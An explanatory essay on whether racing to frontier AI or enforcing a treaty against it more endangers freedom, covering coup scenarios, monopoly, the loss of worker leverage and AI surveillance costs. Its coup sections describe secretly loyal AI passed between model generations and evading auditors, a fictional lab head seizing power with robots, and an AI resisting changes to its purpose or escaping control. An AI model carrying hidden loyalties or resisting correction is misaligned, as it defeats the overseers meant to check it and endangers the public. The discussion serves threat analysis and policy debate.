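# Does Racing to Advanced AI Threaten Freedom More Than a Treaty to Stop It?

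## The charge against AI treaties and the reply to it

Opponents of an international agreement to stop the most advanced AI object that nobody could enforce it without authoritarian surveillance and coercion. Supporters reply that building such AI without restraint is the greater danger to freedom, because it could let a few people watch a whole population cheaply, take over a state and stay in power. Opponents answer that whoever enforced the agreement would control AI, and could become the kind of tyrant the agreement was meant to prevent.

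### Terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The companies that build them include Anthropic (whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, figures often in this dispute), OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. Developers train and run AI using compute, which is computing power, mainly from specialised chips in data centres. Treaty proposals concentrate on compute because inspectors can find and count chips, but not ideas or copies of software.

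Superintelligence is AI that far outperforms all humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Campaigners and legislators set different thresholds for it, which affects how much anyone would have to police. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, sets the threshold at outperforming all humans at most cognitive tasks (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, summarises a US bill with a lower threshold. The bill would ban any system that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, any system that someone could easily modify to do so, and any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A regulator would therefore have to judge what a system might become as well as what it does now.

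A pause is an enforced halt or slowdown of frontier AI development, whether temporary or indefinite. Enforcement matters to this dispute because a company that slows down voluntarily coerces nobody. Amodei (2026) uses the word more narrowly in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He rejects a pause but proposes "pacing", which means slowing development to leave time for safety work without halting the training of models. Pacing required by law would still be a pause as defined here.

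An AI treaty is an agreement between states to limit AI development and verify compliance. The enforcing body is the national or international institution that checks compliance and punishes violations. Treaties could differ greatly in how much they forbid. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) describes a range of possible agreements that Amodei ordered from easiest to hardest. The easiest is a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Next come joint testing of models before release, then a speed limit on AI that builds better versions of itself, and finally a substantial cut in the overall rate of development. The charge of authoritarianism has little force against the easiest agreement and a great deal against the hardest, so it helps to ask which one a critic has in mind.

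Authoritarian rule is government that its subjects can neither remove nor effectively check. It punishes political opposition but may leave much of private life alone, as Franco's government did in Spain in its later decades. Totalitarian rule also tries to direct work, belief, family and friendship, as Stalin's government did. A government can have intrusive powers without being either. For example, tax inspectors can demand a citizen's accounts in a country where courts and voters restrain them. To support the charge, a critic must therefore show that a treaty needs intrusive inspection and also explain why courts, legislatures and rival states would fail to restrain the inspectors.

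### The charge

The simplest charge against AI treaties is that stopping AI everywhere requires watching and coercing everyone. A trained model is a file, and files are easy to copy. If ninety-nine developers obey a ban, the hundredth can still build the banned AI, and the result may affect everyone. An effective ban therefore has to cover countries that never signed it, and the signatories would have to pressure them with chip embargoes, sanctions or, in the extreme case, force.

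Monitoring would also have to expand over time. As chips improve and training methods become more efficient, a model that needs a giant data centre today may later need only a modest one, and eventually perhaps a machine that fits under a desk. Inspectors who started with a limited number of very large buildings would then have to check small ones, and later ordinary computers. Matthew Barnett argued in 2023 that an indefinite pause would either collapse or need increasingly draconian international pressure to sustain it, and Nora Belrose held that an effective treaty would involve some degree of global tyranny.

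Both arguments depend on the treaty being strict and long-lasting. A treaty that is loosely enforced, or that lapses after three years, does not require monitoring what people do at their desks. David Manheim made roughly this point against Belrose, arguing that most treaties do some good without fully achieving their aims and that none has yet produced a global tyranny. Whether that is an adequate answer depends on what the pause is for. If the aim is to gain time, partial compliance may gain some. If a single superintelligence in the wrong hands would do irreversible harm, partial compliance may be worth very little, and it becomes much harder to answer the critics' claim that a treaty must either fail or become tyrannical.

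### Three versions of the reply

People who say that racing is the real authoritarian danger can mean quite different things by it.

- The weak version: racing to build advanced AI also carries some risk of authoritarian rule.
- The middle version: that risk is larger than the risk a treaty would bring.
- The strong version: superintelligence ends in dictatorship whoever builds it, whether a democracy, a dictatorship or a well-meaning company.

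People can easily slide from one version to another, partly because evidence for the weak version is much easier to find. Let R be the chance that racing ends in lasting unchecked rule, and T the chance that a treaty does. The weak version is only that R is above zero. If R is 5% and T is 10%, the weak version is true, but the treaty is still worse for freedom. Still, a critic who accepts the weak version can no longer reject a policy just because it carries a risk of tyranny, since building AI carries one too. Someone who wants a pause for another reason, such as fear of human extinction, may need no more than that.

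To justify a pause as a protection of freedom, an advocate needs the middle version, that R is larger than T. Even this is a simplification. The comparison has to include severity and duration as well as likelihood, because a dictatorship that falls after ten years is a smaller loss than one that never falls.

T also has to include the risk from treaties that fail. A treaty might break down after governments have registered every large data centre and put the chips under a few officials, and the race would then resume with those officials well placed to win it. Whether a treaty is safer than racing can therefore depend on how likely it is to hold, as some invented numbers show. Suppose R is 20%, a treaty that holds carries a 5% risk of tyranny, and one that collapses carries 25%, slightly worse than never having tried. If the treaty has a 60% chance of holding, the total risk is 0.6 × 5%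 + 0.4 × 25% = 13%, and the treaty is safer. If it has only a 10% chance of holding, the total is 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 25% = 23%, and racing is safer.

The strong version can also justify a pause, and it requires less comparison. If superintelligence almost always brings dictatorship, then nearly any treaty that prevents superintelligence and leaves a fair chance of staying free is an improvement. The strong version also rules out the hope that freedom would survive if the right country or company got there first. But if building superintelligence ends in dictatorship at any date, a pause of a few years only postpones the dictatorship, and the treaty has to last until someone finds a way to change the outcome. This is awkward for the strong version's supporters, because open-ended enforcement is what the critics find most alarming. The middle version fits a temporary pause better, provided the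 time is used to lower R, for example through laws against the political misuse of AI or better methods of checking whom a model really serves.

The reply is therefore a comparison, so each side has to estimate both R and T. A treaty advocate who proves that AI could support a permanent dictatorship has estimated only R, and a critic who proves that an inspectorate could turn into a secret police has estimated only T. Both also need to compare the treaty with the world that several more years of racing would produce, which may be much less free than the present one. The treaty's results would depend on which governments actually ran it.

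### From the 2023 letter to the autumn of 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, calling on AI companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest, for at least six months. Amodei wrote three years later that slowing down had made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones.

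In September 2023 the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for discussing how to do the most good, held a debate on pausing AI. The participants agreed that AI was dangerous but disagreed about almost everything else, including what "pause" meant. Quintin Pope thought the centralisation of power was the biggest threat from AI, so he opposed rules that would concentrate AI in a few supposedly safer companies.

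In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released its Statement on Superintelligence, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. (The institute's website now dates the announcement to 2026.) Hardin lists the loss of freedoms and civil liberties among the dangers of the race, alongside economic displacement and extinction, but does not compare them with the dangers of enforcing a ban. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, described it as a demand for adequate safety measures rather than a ban or moratorium in the usual sense.

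On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a more cautious request, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, meaning AI research that AI systems carry out. They argued that such research might speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, that competition keeps each company and country from slowing down alone, and that the world has no means of slowing down together. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, counted 1,134 signatories that day, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and noted that they were not yet asking anyone to pause or slow down. The number of signatories later rose to 1,171.

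The signatories wanted the option of a slowdown but left open who would control it. This matters for the dispute about freedom because a mechanism that can slow every developer in the world is powerful even if no one has used it. One signatory, Christian Ryan of Anthropic, wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* that, as a foreign national, he saw US support for the effort as existential for "the liberties of the free world".

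On 8 September 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence in the United Kingdom. More than 70 MPs and peers then urged the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back it and to seek an international agreement. The government declined to support the bill (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

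On 12 September Amodei published his plan for pacing, in three steps: independent evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and attempted coordination with authoritarian governments. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the plan's direction within nine hours. David Sacks, a former Trump official, objected that a slowdown would let adversaries catch up. Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian AI company Cohere, warned that a handful of powerful companies in one country would be setting the limits for everyone (quoted by Huamani and Chan). In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) noted that Amodei's company was winning the race he proposed to slow, and asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all.

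On 23 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a US bill that would ban superintelligence permanently, pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place, and punish violations with up to 20 years in prison. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, said it was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Six days later, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord that Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described as voluntary and as covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

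In November, Amodei went further than his September plan and outlined legislation that would include speed limits on AI that improves itself. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI infeasible and undesirable, in part because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Some people demand a treaty out of the same fear of tyranny.

### The positions and what divides them

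People who support a pause to protect freedom hold the middle or the strong version of the reply. Their most direct opponents think the body enforcing the pause would be the more dangerous concentration of power (a shift of control over a society to a few people whom others can no longer check). Two other groups accept that AI could bring tyranny but still reject a pause. One wants to spread AI widely so that nobody has a monopoly on it. The other, which includes Amodei, wants democracies to stay ahead of dictatorships, though Amodei would have them use part of their lead to slow down. The White House has preferred to press ahead and leave most of the restraint to the companies.

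These groups disagree about values less than one might expect, since almost all of them say they fear unchecked power. They disagree mainly about the answers to these questions:

- How likely is it that advanced AI would let a few people take over a state, and could anyone remove them afterwards?
- Would a pause prevent AI-driven mass surveillance, or do existing models already suffice for it?
- How far into ordinary life would treaty inspectors have to reach, and would that reach grow as chips and methods improve?
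- Who could check the enforcing body, and would it be allowed to build what it forbids to others?
- Would spreading AI widely, or keeping democracies in the lead, protect freedom better than a pause?
- What have governments done with the powers over AI that they already hold?
- If both courses can end in tyranny, which tyranny would be easier to undo?

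## How advanced AI could let a few people seize and keep power

Rulers have always needed other people's cooperation. A president who wants to cancel an election needs soldiers to hold the streets, officials to pass on the orders and workers to keep the power stations running, and any of them can refuse. Sometimes doing nothing is enough, as when an army stays in its barracks while a crowd takes the palace. Most people who expect AI to bring tyranny start from the possibility that machines could do all this work and would not refuse.

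Rulers' dependence on other people has never been a complete protection against tyranny. Stalin found enough people to run his police and camps. But *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that even totalitarian states needed human agents, which left people some influence, and that regimes tended to collapse eventually if they failed to meet basic human needs. AI could remove these limits on a regime's power.

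Whether the danger of a few people using advanced AI to seize and keep power is a reason to stop racing depends on whether haste and rivalry cause that danger, or whether powerful AI would create it even without them.

### What would make a coup easier

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar give the most detailed account in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, a nonprofit that researches how society should handle very advanced AI. They consider coups by very small groups, or even one person, and think the most likely plotters are heads of AI companies, heads of state and military officials.

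They have in mind AI that outperforms the best human experts at skills useful for seizing power, such as designing weapons, planning, persuading and hacking, and that can also control robots good enough to replace soldiers. They acknowledged that the AI of April 2025 was far from this. They estimate that by 2030 one company could run 1 to 10 billion copies of a human-level AI, if each copy needs no more computation than a human brain. Each copy could work around the clock, about five times as many hours as a person, so the copies could do the work of 5 to 50 billion people. If each copy needed a hundred times the brain's computation, the figure would drop to 50 to 500 million people, which is still a larger workforce than most countries have.

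The simplest danger is an AI workforce that obeys one leader. Such a workforce could arise without anyone planning a coup. An AI company might train the AIs that do its engineering to follow any legal instruction, and decide against further ethical limits because they slow down the work. A government buying robot soldiers in a hurry might train them to obey both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first. A popular president might insist that AI throughout the executive branch give priority to his directives, and get his way despite protests and resignations. These leaders already have legitimate authority, so their demand for obedience looks normal. It is also hard to specify in advance when a machine should disobey, such as whose reading of the law an AI soldier should obey when a president and a supreme court disagree.

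Competition makes some of these power grabs more likely, especially military competition, because a country that fears a rival is less willing to take the time to test its robots. But a president could automate the civil service even without a rival, as long as AI could do the work.

AI could also have a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve one person or group against its stated purpose. Forethought considers the head of an AI company the most likely source, because AI that helps build its own successors could pass a hidden loyalty on to them, and eventually into systems that armies and ministries buy. In 2025 the researchers thought it would be very difficult to give a prominent model a secret loyalty unnoticed, since it would take a lot of technical work and someone would probably see it. Automating AI research would remove the people who might notice. Detection methods would also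 improve, and the researchers do not claim that hiding a loyalty will always be easier than finding one, but they worry that a company hiding one may have much better AI than its auditors.

Even if soldiers were still human and AI systems were honest, a few people could gain a large advantage if nobody else could use the best AI. Companies use new models for months before releasing them, and they will probably never release the most dangerous capabilities. When AI is improving quickly, a few months can mean a large gap in ability. Inside a company, ordinary employees may lose access for security reasons or lose their jobs to AI, while a chief executive can demand an exemption and a head of state can cite national security to get access. Precautions against terrorists and foreign spies can make a coup more likely, because they limit powerful AI to a few people.

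Racing has mixed effects on the risk of a coup, because rivalry between companies gives some protection that rivalry between states may take away. Companies that compete for customers have a reason to release what they build, and several developers of similar strength can check one another's systems for hidden loyalties. Forethought considers the risk of a coup significantly higher when a single project is developing frontier AI. But a government afraid of losing to a foreign rival may merge its companies into one national project, and a US congressional commission has already called for a Manhattan Project for AI.

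### Routes to power

Someone with these advantages could take control of an army that has already automated much of its force. The chain of command might give one person too much authority, or the machines might be secretly designed to obey someone outside it. A plotter with far better hacking tools than anyone else could also break into the machines, and many of them might share the same weaknesses if one developer's AI had designed most of them. The plotter would not need the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

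Another route is to build a private force. This is normally slow and hard to keep secret because it takes many people. Forethought imagines a company that automates its own research, then replaces its workers, and uses trillions of dollars in revenue and investment to build factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break up the company as a monopoly, the chief executive orders the robots to make tiny drones, which disable key officials and patrol the capital. This route demands the most from the technology. The company would need to gain an enormous lead and a large industrial base before the state acted.

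An elected leader could instead dismantle the checks on his power from inside, which political scientists call backsliding. Governments often lack the staff to use their legal powers fully. Cheap AI labour would let a leader enforce neglected laws against opponents and extend surveillance. He could also use AI to replace officials who might refuse or leak an improper order, including those who run elections. With exclusive access to the best AI, he could plan campaigns, find loopholes in the constitution and keep each step deniable. This route will probably become possible first, because it does not require a robot army. It does not depend on a race, and a pause would leave it open if AI had already reached the necessary level.

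Forethought describes a fictional scenario in which the dangers combine. In 2030 the US government puts all frontier AI development under one authority, Project Prometheus, and appoints Dr Nathan Reeves to lead it. Once the project has AI that can improve itself, Reeves gradually replaces his researchers with AI that answers only to him. He comes to fear that Pentagon officials will turn the technology into a weapon, and an AI adviser that only he can consult suggests making every future system secretly loyal to him. Each generation of AI passes this loyalty to the next. Outside testers don't detect it because their tools are far less advanced, and the armed forces deploy drones, tanks and communication networks that secretly serve Reeves. When the president tries to escalate a conflict with a foreign power, Reeves has robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

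Reeves does not set out to be a dictator, and by the time he acts there is little anyone can do to stop him. The better chances come much earlier, when the government gets rid of every competing developer and when the human researchers leave. The government in this story has ended the race between companies by creating a monopoly. An AI treaty that approved a single developer could put someone in much the same position as Reeves.

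### Safeguards against a coup

Forethought proposes measures for companies and governments to adopt before AI can give a plotter much help:

- Developers would train AI to obey the law, and to refuse to help anyone insert a secret loyalty or get around a company's security. Governments would forbid the use of official AI for party advantage, and would divide command so that no one person directs enough military AI for a coup.
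- Independent auditors would examine models, training data and code for hidden loyalties. Companies would design their security to withstand their own senior executives, for example by having several people review all the code that goes into a model.
- Companies would tell employees, auditors and legislators from all major parties what their internal models can do, and would share most of those abilities widely. Armies would buy AI from several independent developers.

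The researchers concede that anyone powerful enough to attempt a coup may be powerful enough to remove many of these safeguards. They answer that a government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms of service on its own, and that many potential plotters are opportunists who would try only if an easy chance came up. They also argue that powerful people have reason to support the safeguards now, while none of them knows who would be in a position to seize power.

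The researchers call the risk of a coup "alarmingly high", without giving a number, but think countermeasures could make it very low if work began at once. If that is right, R, the risk from racing, could fall a good deal without any pause. A pause advocate can reply that the safeguards have to be ready before the AI is, and that companies in a race resist anything that slows their engineers. This is a reasonable argument for more time, but not for an indefinite pause.

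### Does superintelligence end democracy whoever builds it?

In *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy*, Michael Dickens (2026) comes close to the strong version of the reply to the critics. He argues that even an aligned artificial superintelligence (ASI), one that reliably does what its controllers want, would by default produce a global dictatorship. He asks what would happen if DARPA, the US military's research agency, built the first one and the head of the programme decided to take power. If the president ordered the army to capture the data centres, the superintelligence could defeat it, and the agency could refuse any demand from Congress to hand over control. Democracy would then survive only if whoever controlled the superintelligence allowed it to.

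This argument depends almost entirely on the claim that a superintelligence could beat any army. Dickens bases the claim on arguments that a misaligned superintelligence could defeat humanity, reasoning that one under human control would be just as strong. If he is right, the danger exists even without a race, because a single cautious laboratory that took twenty years to build a superintelligence would end up with the same power over everyone else.

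Dickens allows two exceptions, one of which is that AI might progress slowly. Democracy then has a chance if control of AI is widely spread at every stage and no new generation of AI is strong enough to overpower all the copies of the previous one.

A crude calculation with invented numbers suggests that the more concentrated AI is, the smaller the advance a developer needs to overpower everyone else. Suppose one developer runs a share s of the world's AI, everyone else runs the previous generation, and each of the developer's copies is worth k of theirs in a conflict. If strength simply adds up, the developer can overpower everyone else once s × k is greater than 1 − s. A developer with a fifth of the world's AI would need each copy to be worth more than four old ones, while any improvement would be enough for a developer with half.

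Racing could make k larger, particularly if companies use AI to speed up AI research, but close rivals keep the leader from getting a whole generation ahead. Dickens thinks it extremely risky to count on slow progress. He adds that spreading AI widely would also spread the means of misusing it, and is probably not worth it.

The other exception is that the superintelligence itself might protect democracy and refuse orders that violated civil liberties. Somebody would have to train it this way while outsiders could still supervise the training, perhaps under laws that required the process to be public and open to audit. The AI would also have to resist later attempts to change its purpose, or its controllers could remove the protections. That resistance would make any mistake in the original design very hard to correct. Another drawback, according to Dickens, is that an AI that protected liberal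 democracy forever would rule out any better system.

One commenter on the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that with dozens of serious developers in rival countries, a messy balance is more likely than a monopoly. The commenter added that overwhelming military superiority did not give the United States political control of Vietnam, Afghanistan or Iraq, that nuclear weapons did not produce totalitarian rule, and that people inside an organisation often defect from or sabotage an illegitimate grab for power. On LessWrong, a discussion site where many AI researchers write, other commenters noted that Oppenheimer did not take over the United States with the atomic bomb, and argued that officials would probably notice what a laboratory was about to achieve and step in first. One of them pointed out that Anthropic had used its AI's hacking skills in a project to fix vulnerabilities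 when it could have kept them secret for an attack.

Some of these comparisons are weaker than they look. The United States struggled in Iraq partly because it relied on soldiers it did not want to lose and local officials it could not trust, and a ruler with an AI workforce might need neither. Advanced AI might also be able to run ministries and arrest journalists, which nuclear weapons cannot do. Defectors are an obstacle only while the organisation still includes people with something to leak.

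The objections about rivals and timing are stronger. The commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum distinguished a godlike AI, which might take 5 to 15 years even on aggressive forecasts, from a data centre full of brilliant AI workers. The data centre would depend on its host country for electricity and staff, so the government could still threaten to cut it off. Dickens's argument works best if AI jumps suddenly to the godlike kind, and needs extra steps if the weaker kind comes first and the rest of society has years to react. But if officials step in, they may only change who holds the power. The LessWrong commenter who expected officials to step in, a non-American, also worried that more than 95% of people would then have no say.

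Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue more broadly in *Liberalism Forever* that democratic institutions would hold. They compare those who predict disaster with Karl Marx, who saw real problems in industrial capitalism but did not foresee that democracies would respond with welfare states. They see no obvious way for AI in a liberal democracy to produce an institution with uncontested military and economic power, because elections, separated powers and individual rights exist to prevent that. They add that nothing in history has had that much power.

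Goldstein and Salib's argument seems more convincing against a gradual drift than against a coup. Many groups in a free society probably would not agree to set up an all-powerful institution, but Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe people who would seize power without those groups' agreement. Goldstein and Salib also suggest that a ruler's AI agents might have their own goals and come into conflict with him, as human subordinates do. That could limit a dictator only if his AI was not fully loyal, and AI that nobody fully controls is dangerous for other reasons.

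### Monopoly without a coup

A few people might also gain lasting power legally, if they owned the AI that did most of the world's work. In the 2023 debate on pausing AI, Quintin Pope gave two reasons to expect centralisation: AI is easier to control than people are, and its development favours large organisations.

Pope compared the methods people use to control each other with those developers use to control AI. A manager can argue with an employee, but a developer can try a thousand different instructions on an AI without it knowing about the earlier attempts. Developers choose all of an AI's training data and what to reward, whereas a school shapes only a small part of a child's experience. Developers can also alter an AI's internal workings directly, which the law would not let them do to an employee. Research on controlling AI progresses faster too, because researchers can restore an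 AI to exactly its earlier state after a failed experiment. Success is also worth far more, because a $50 million process that would hardly pay for itself by making one human perfectly obedient could produce any number of obedient copies of an AI.

Some readers replied that very capable AI might use its access to its own code to escape control. If they are right, AI would be less useful to a would-be dictator, but the AI itself would be more dangerous to everyone. Pope's argument about tyranny depends on control methods working well, and his evidence came from 2023 models. The argument does not depend on a race, since the methods would work just as well for a developer with no competitors.

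Large organisations have an advantage because training a frontier model is expensive while serving one more customer is cheap. If a model costs $1 billion to train, a company with 100 million customers has to recover $10 from each, while a company with one million has to recover $1,000. Economists call an industry a natural monopoly when costs of this kind let one firm supply everyone more cheaply than several could. Forethought sees many features of a natural monopoly in frontier AI, and cites a 2024 forecast that the largest training run would cost over a billion dollars by the start of 2027. Data centres cost much more. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) cites Project Stargate, a $500 billion plan for AI infrastructure that OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced with President Trump in January 2025.

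A developer that gets ahead can use its income to buy more chips, or lobby for rules that burden its competitors. If AI takes over AI research, the leader may also improve faster than anyone else. Still, high costs had not yet produced a single winner when the Forethought researchers wrote. By April 2025 three companies, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, had each held the top score on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. Pope also recognised that AI can work against concentration. Because a trained model is cheap to run, almost anyone can use skills that once belonged to a few highly paid experts. That spreads the benefits of AI, though the owner can withdraw access from customers who rent it at any time.

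Racing speeds up the spending that drives smaller developers out of the market, but it also keeps several large ones in business. Pope thought that a pause covering all the leading companies would probably reduce centralisation by letting others catch up, but that if it covered only half of them, the rest would pull further ahead.

Goldstein and Salib doubt that a monopoly would last in a democracy. Standard Oil and U.S. Steel once had enormous leads, but neither dominates world markets today. The US government broke up Standard Oil, and rivals and substitutes can erode a company's lead even without government action. If one private company owned all the AI labour, they argue, taxing, regulating or even expropriating it would be politically easy because nearly every voter would gain. Forethought's story of the chief executive with the drones begins with such an attempt to break up a company.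 Which account is more realistic depends largely on when the government acts. Standard Oil could not have resisted a court order by force, and neither could an AI company until it had robots and factories, or controlled systems the army relied on.

### When the state no longer needs its citizens' work

Ordinary people's power over governments comes partly from votes and partly from being useful, because they pay taxes, serve in armies and can go on strike. Drago and Laine think most people's power comes mainly from the value of their work, and that AI could take that value away.

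Kulveit and colleagues describe how this could happen in a state whose elections continue as before. They follow the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive because they needed their people. A government that wants educated workers has a reason to build schools, and one that needs willing soldiers has a reason to extend political rights. If AI does most of the work and provides most of the tax revenue, those reasons weaken. Automated police and soldiers would also make protest less threatening to the government. Politicians might still win elections, but they would increasingly rely on AI to tell them what laws to pass and even what the existing law was. A government would also lose less by ignoring its voters.

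The closest existing examples are rentier states, which live mainly on income from a resource such as oil. Drago and Laine cite a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Each country had resource income of a little over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under the same autocrat since the 1970s, when both were desperately poor. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was 263 per thousand in 1971 and still 109 in 2010, while the president's small entourage kept the money. Omanis were far better off, but neither ruler depended on ordinary people's taxes, and people in neither country could vote their ruler out.

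Norway is the obvious exception. It has used its oil to build a fund worth more than $300,000 per citizen and remains one of the most democratic countries in the world. But it was already a stable democracy with an honest civil service when it found the oil. Drago and Laine cite research by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies did not. This is good news for Norway and perhaps for other established democracies, including the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are, but it is much less reassuring for people in countries whose institutions are already weak.

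Goldstein and Salib object that the comparison with oil states is mistaken. The economist Hazem Beblawi's theory of the rentier state applies to income from abroad that few citizens help to produce, and the state typically owns the oil. In a country that taxes private AI companies, the government would still depend on citizens, because the owners of the AI could withhold their taxes or threaten to shut down production. Voters would also demand redistribution if AI took their jobs, and the money they received would allow them to remain the economy's main customers.

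The public's power depends heavily on how many people own AI. If millions do, a government has to keep them content, but if five people own nearly all of it, their threat to shut down production gives power to those five and not to the public. Goldstein and Salib reply that a democratic leader still needs a majority of votes, so the five would be easy to outvote. That is true as long as the people or machines with the weapons obey whoever wins. Kulveit and colleagues see a further problem with redistribution, because people who live on state payments have little to bargain with if the state decides to cut those payments.

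It is also uncertain whether human work will lose its value. Matthew Barnett, the critic of an indefinite pause, estimated a roughly one in three chance that wages would fall below subsistence level before 2045. Goldstein and Salib note that people may keep earning high wages even when AI is better at every task, because AI's time will be worth more on tasks other than the ones people do. They add that this may not hold if people and AI compete for scarce resources, such as energy or land.

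Competition matters more to this argument than to the arguments about coups. A company that keeps people in charge of its decisions may lose to one that does not, and Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to face similar pressure from foreign rivals. But this is a race to use AI rather than to build stronger AI, so a pause on frontier development would still leave companies free to replace workers with existing models. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption they share. A pause would interrupt that progress and, if it came early enough, might preserve the jobs that existing AI could not yet do. If existing AI could already do most jobs, protecting workers' bargaining power would require limits on how employers and governments used AI, or wider ownership of it, with or without a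 pause.

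## How AI makes mass surveillance cheap, and whether a pause would stop it

Watching a whole population used to take a great many people, as it did in East Germany. In the 1950s and 1960s, the FBI tracked alleged communists with wiretaps, opened mail, informants and paper index cards. In *AI Surveillance and Social Progress*, Bruce Schneier and Jon Penney (2026) call such methods archaic compared with AI that could detect any broken rule, identify the offender by face and impose a fine immediately.

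Cheap surveillance is probably the most familiar way AI could threaten freedom. But a pause on frontier AI would prevent only the surveillance that needs better AI than governments can already get, so the pause's value depends on how much surveillance that is.

### The shortage of watchers

Governments already collect far more than anyone reads. US banks and other firms send about 4 million reports of suspicious activity a year to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes unit. In *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity*, an episode of the podcast Complex Systems, the host Patrick McKenzie says nobody reads 99.99% of them. His guest, the journalist Garrison Lovely, recalls retired US intelligence officials admitting they could not review even 1% of what they collected. Translators were scarce too, and prosecutors searched a company's emails for a few telling words because they could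 not read them all.

AI can read large amounts of text at very little cost. Some models charge around 10 cents per million tokens, which are fragments of text averaging about three-quarters of a word. If a bank's report runs to 2,000 tokens, a model could read a year's worth, about 4 million reports, for about $800. At ten minutes per report, the same reading would take about 330 staff a year. The US government could have afforded that many staff, so it didn't need AI to read each report once. The bigger change is that an official curious about someone could have a model reread twenty years of reports for about $16,000, looking for signs of that person's religion, debts and friendships.

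*Intelligence Dissolves Privacy*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that the expense of surveillance, as well as the law, has protected privacy. If police searched the phone records of everyone in Los Angeles after a murder, they would waste most of their time on irrelevant people. That practical reason not to do it disappears if the search costs almost nothing. AI can also interpret what it reads. Lovely says that GPT-4 went through the emails of Enron, the energy company that collapsed after an accounting fraud, and found people discussing fraud through an analogy with the Cookie Monster, which a search for the word "fraud" would have missed.

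### The price of watching every camera

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI and other subjects, estimated in March 2026 what it would cost to watch the whole United States. In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, he assumed that the country has 100 million surveillance cameras and that a model examines one frame from each of them every ten seconds. He counted a frame as 1,000 tokens and took a price of 10 cents per million tokens, which he said would buy a pretty good open-weight model that can interpret images. (An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters are public, so that anyone with enough compute can run it.)

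One frame then costs 1,000 ÷ 1,000,000 × $0.10 = $0.0001, or a hundredth of a cent. At one frame every ten seconds, each camera produces about 3.15 million frames a year, which cost $315 to process. For 100 million cameras the total is $31.5 billion, which Patel rounded to $30 billion. Human watchers would cost far more. If one guard could follow twenty screens, covering every camera around the clock would take 21 million guards working forty hours a week.

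The total changes a good deal with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Cost per year |
| --- | --- |
| Original estimate | $31.5 billion |
| 70 million cameras | $22 billion |
| One frame every second | $315 billion |
| One frame every minute | $5.3 billion |
| Only 1% of the cameras | $315 million |

The figure of 70 million cameras is for 2018 and comes from a court brief by employees of technology companies. *I want the deal that the US government got*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the brief at length. The frame rate makes more difference. Someone walking at a normal pace covers about 14 metres in ten seconds, so a frame every ten seconds would usually catch a person crossing a square but could easily miss one handing over an envelope. A government could save money by skipping frames in which nothing had moved. Watching only the cameras near parliaments, universities and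 opposition offices would already be affordable at 2026 prices.

Patel's $30 billion estimate covers only the cost of feeding images into a model, which is just part of the cost of a surveillance state. Having the model write notes would cost extra, as would storing and searching them. Many of the cameras are in car parks and shopfronts, so a government would have to persuade or force their owners to connect them. A note that a man in a red coat crossed the road does not identify him, so the government would also need facial recognition and a database of faces. These additional costs could be large, and there is no reason to expect them to fall as fast as the price of AI.

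According to Patel, the price of a given level of AI ability falls tenfold each year. At that rate, the bill for mass surveillance would be about $3 billion in 2027 and $300 million in 2028, and by 2030 the government might pay less to understand what was happening in every corner of the country than to remodel the White House. The trend may not last, but even if the price only halved each year, the bill would still fall to about $2 billion by 2030.

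Patel slightly overstates the case in concluding that, once the technology exists, the only barrier to mass surveillance is the political expectation that Americans don't do this sort of thing. A government would still need the cameras and people willing to run the system. It would also face legal limits, though US law leaves a large gap.

### Buying data instead of getting a warrant

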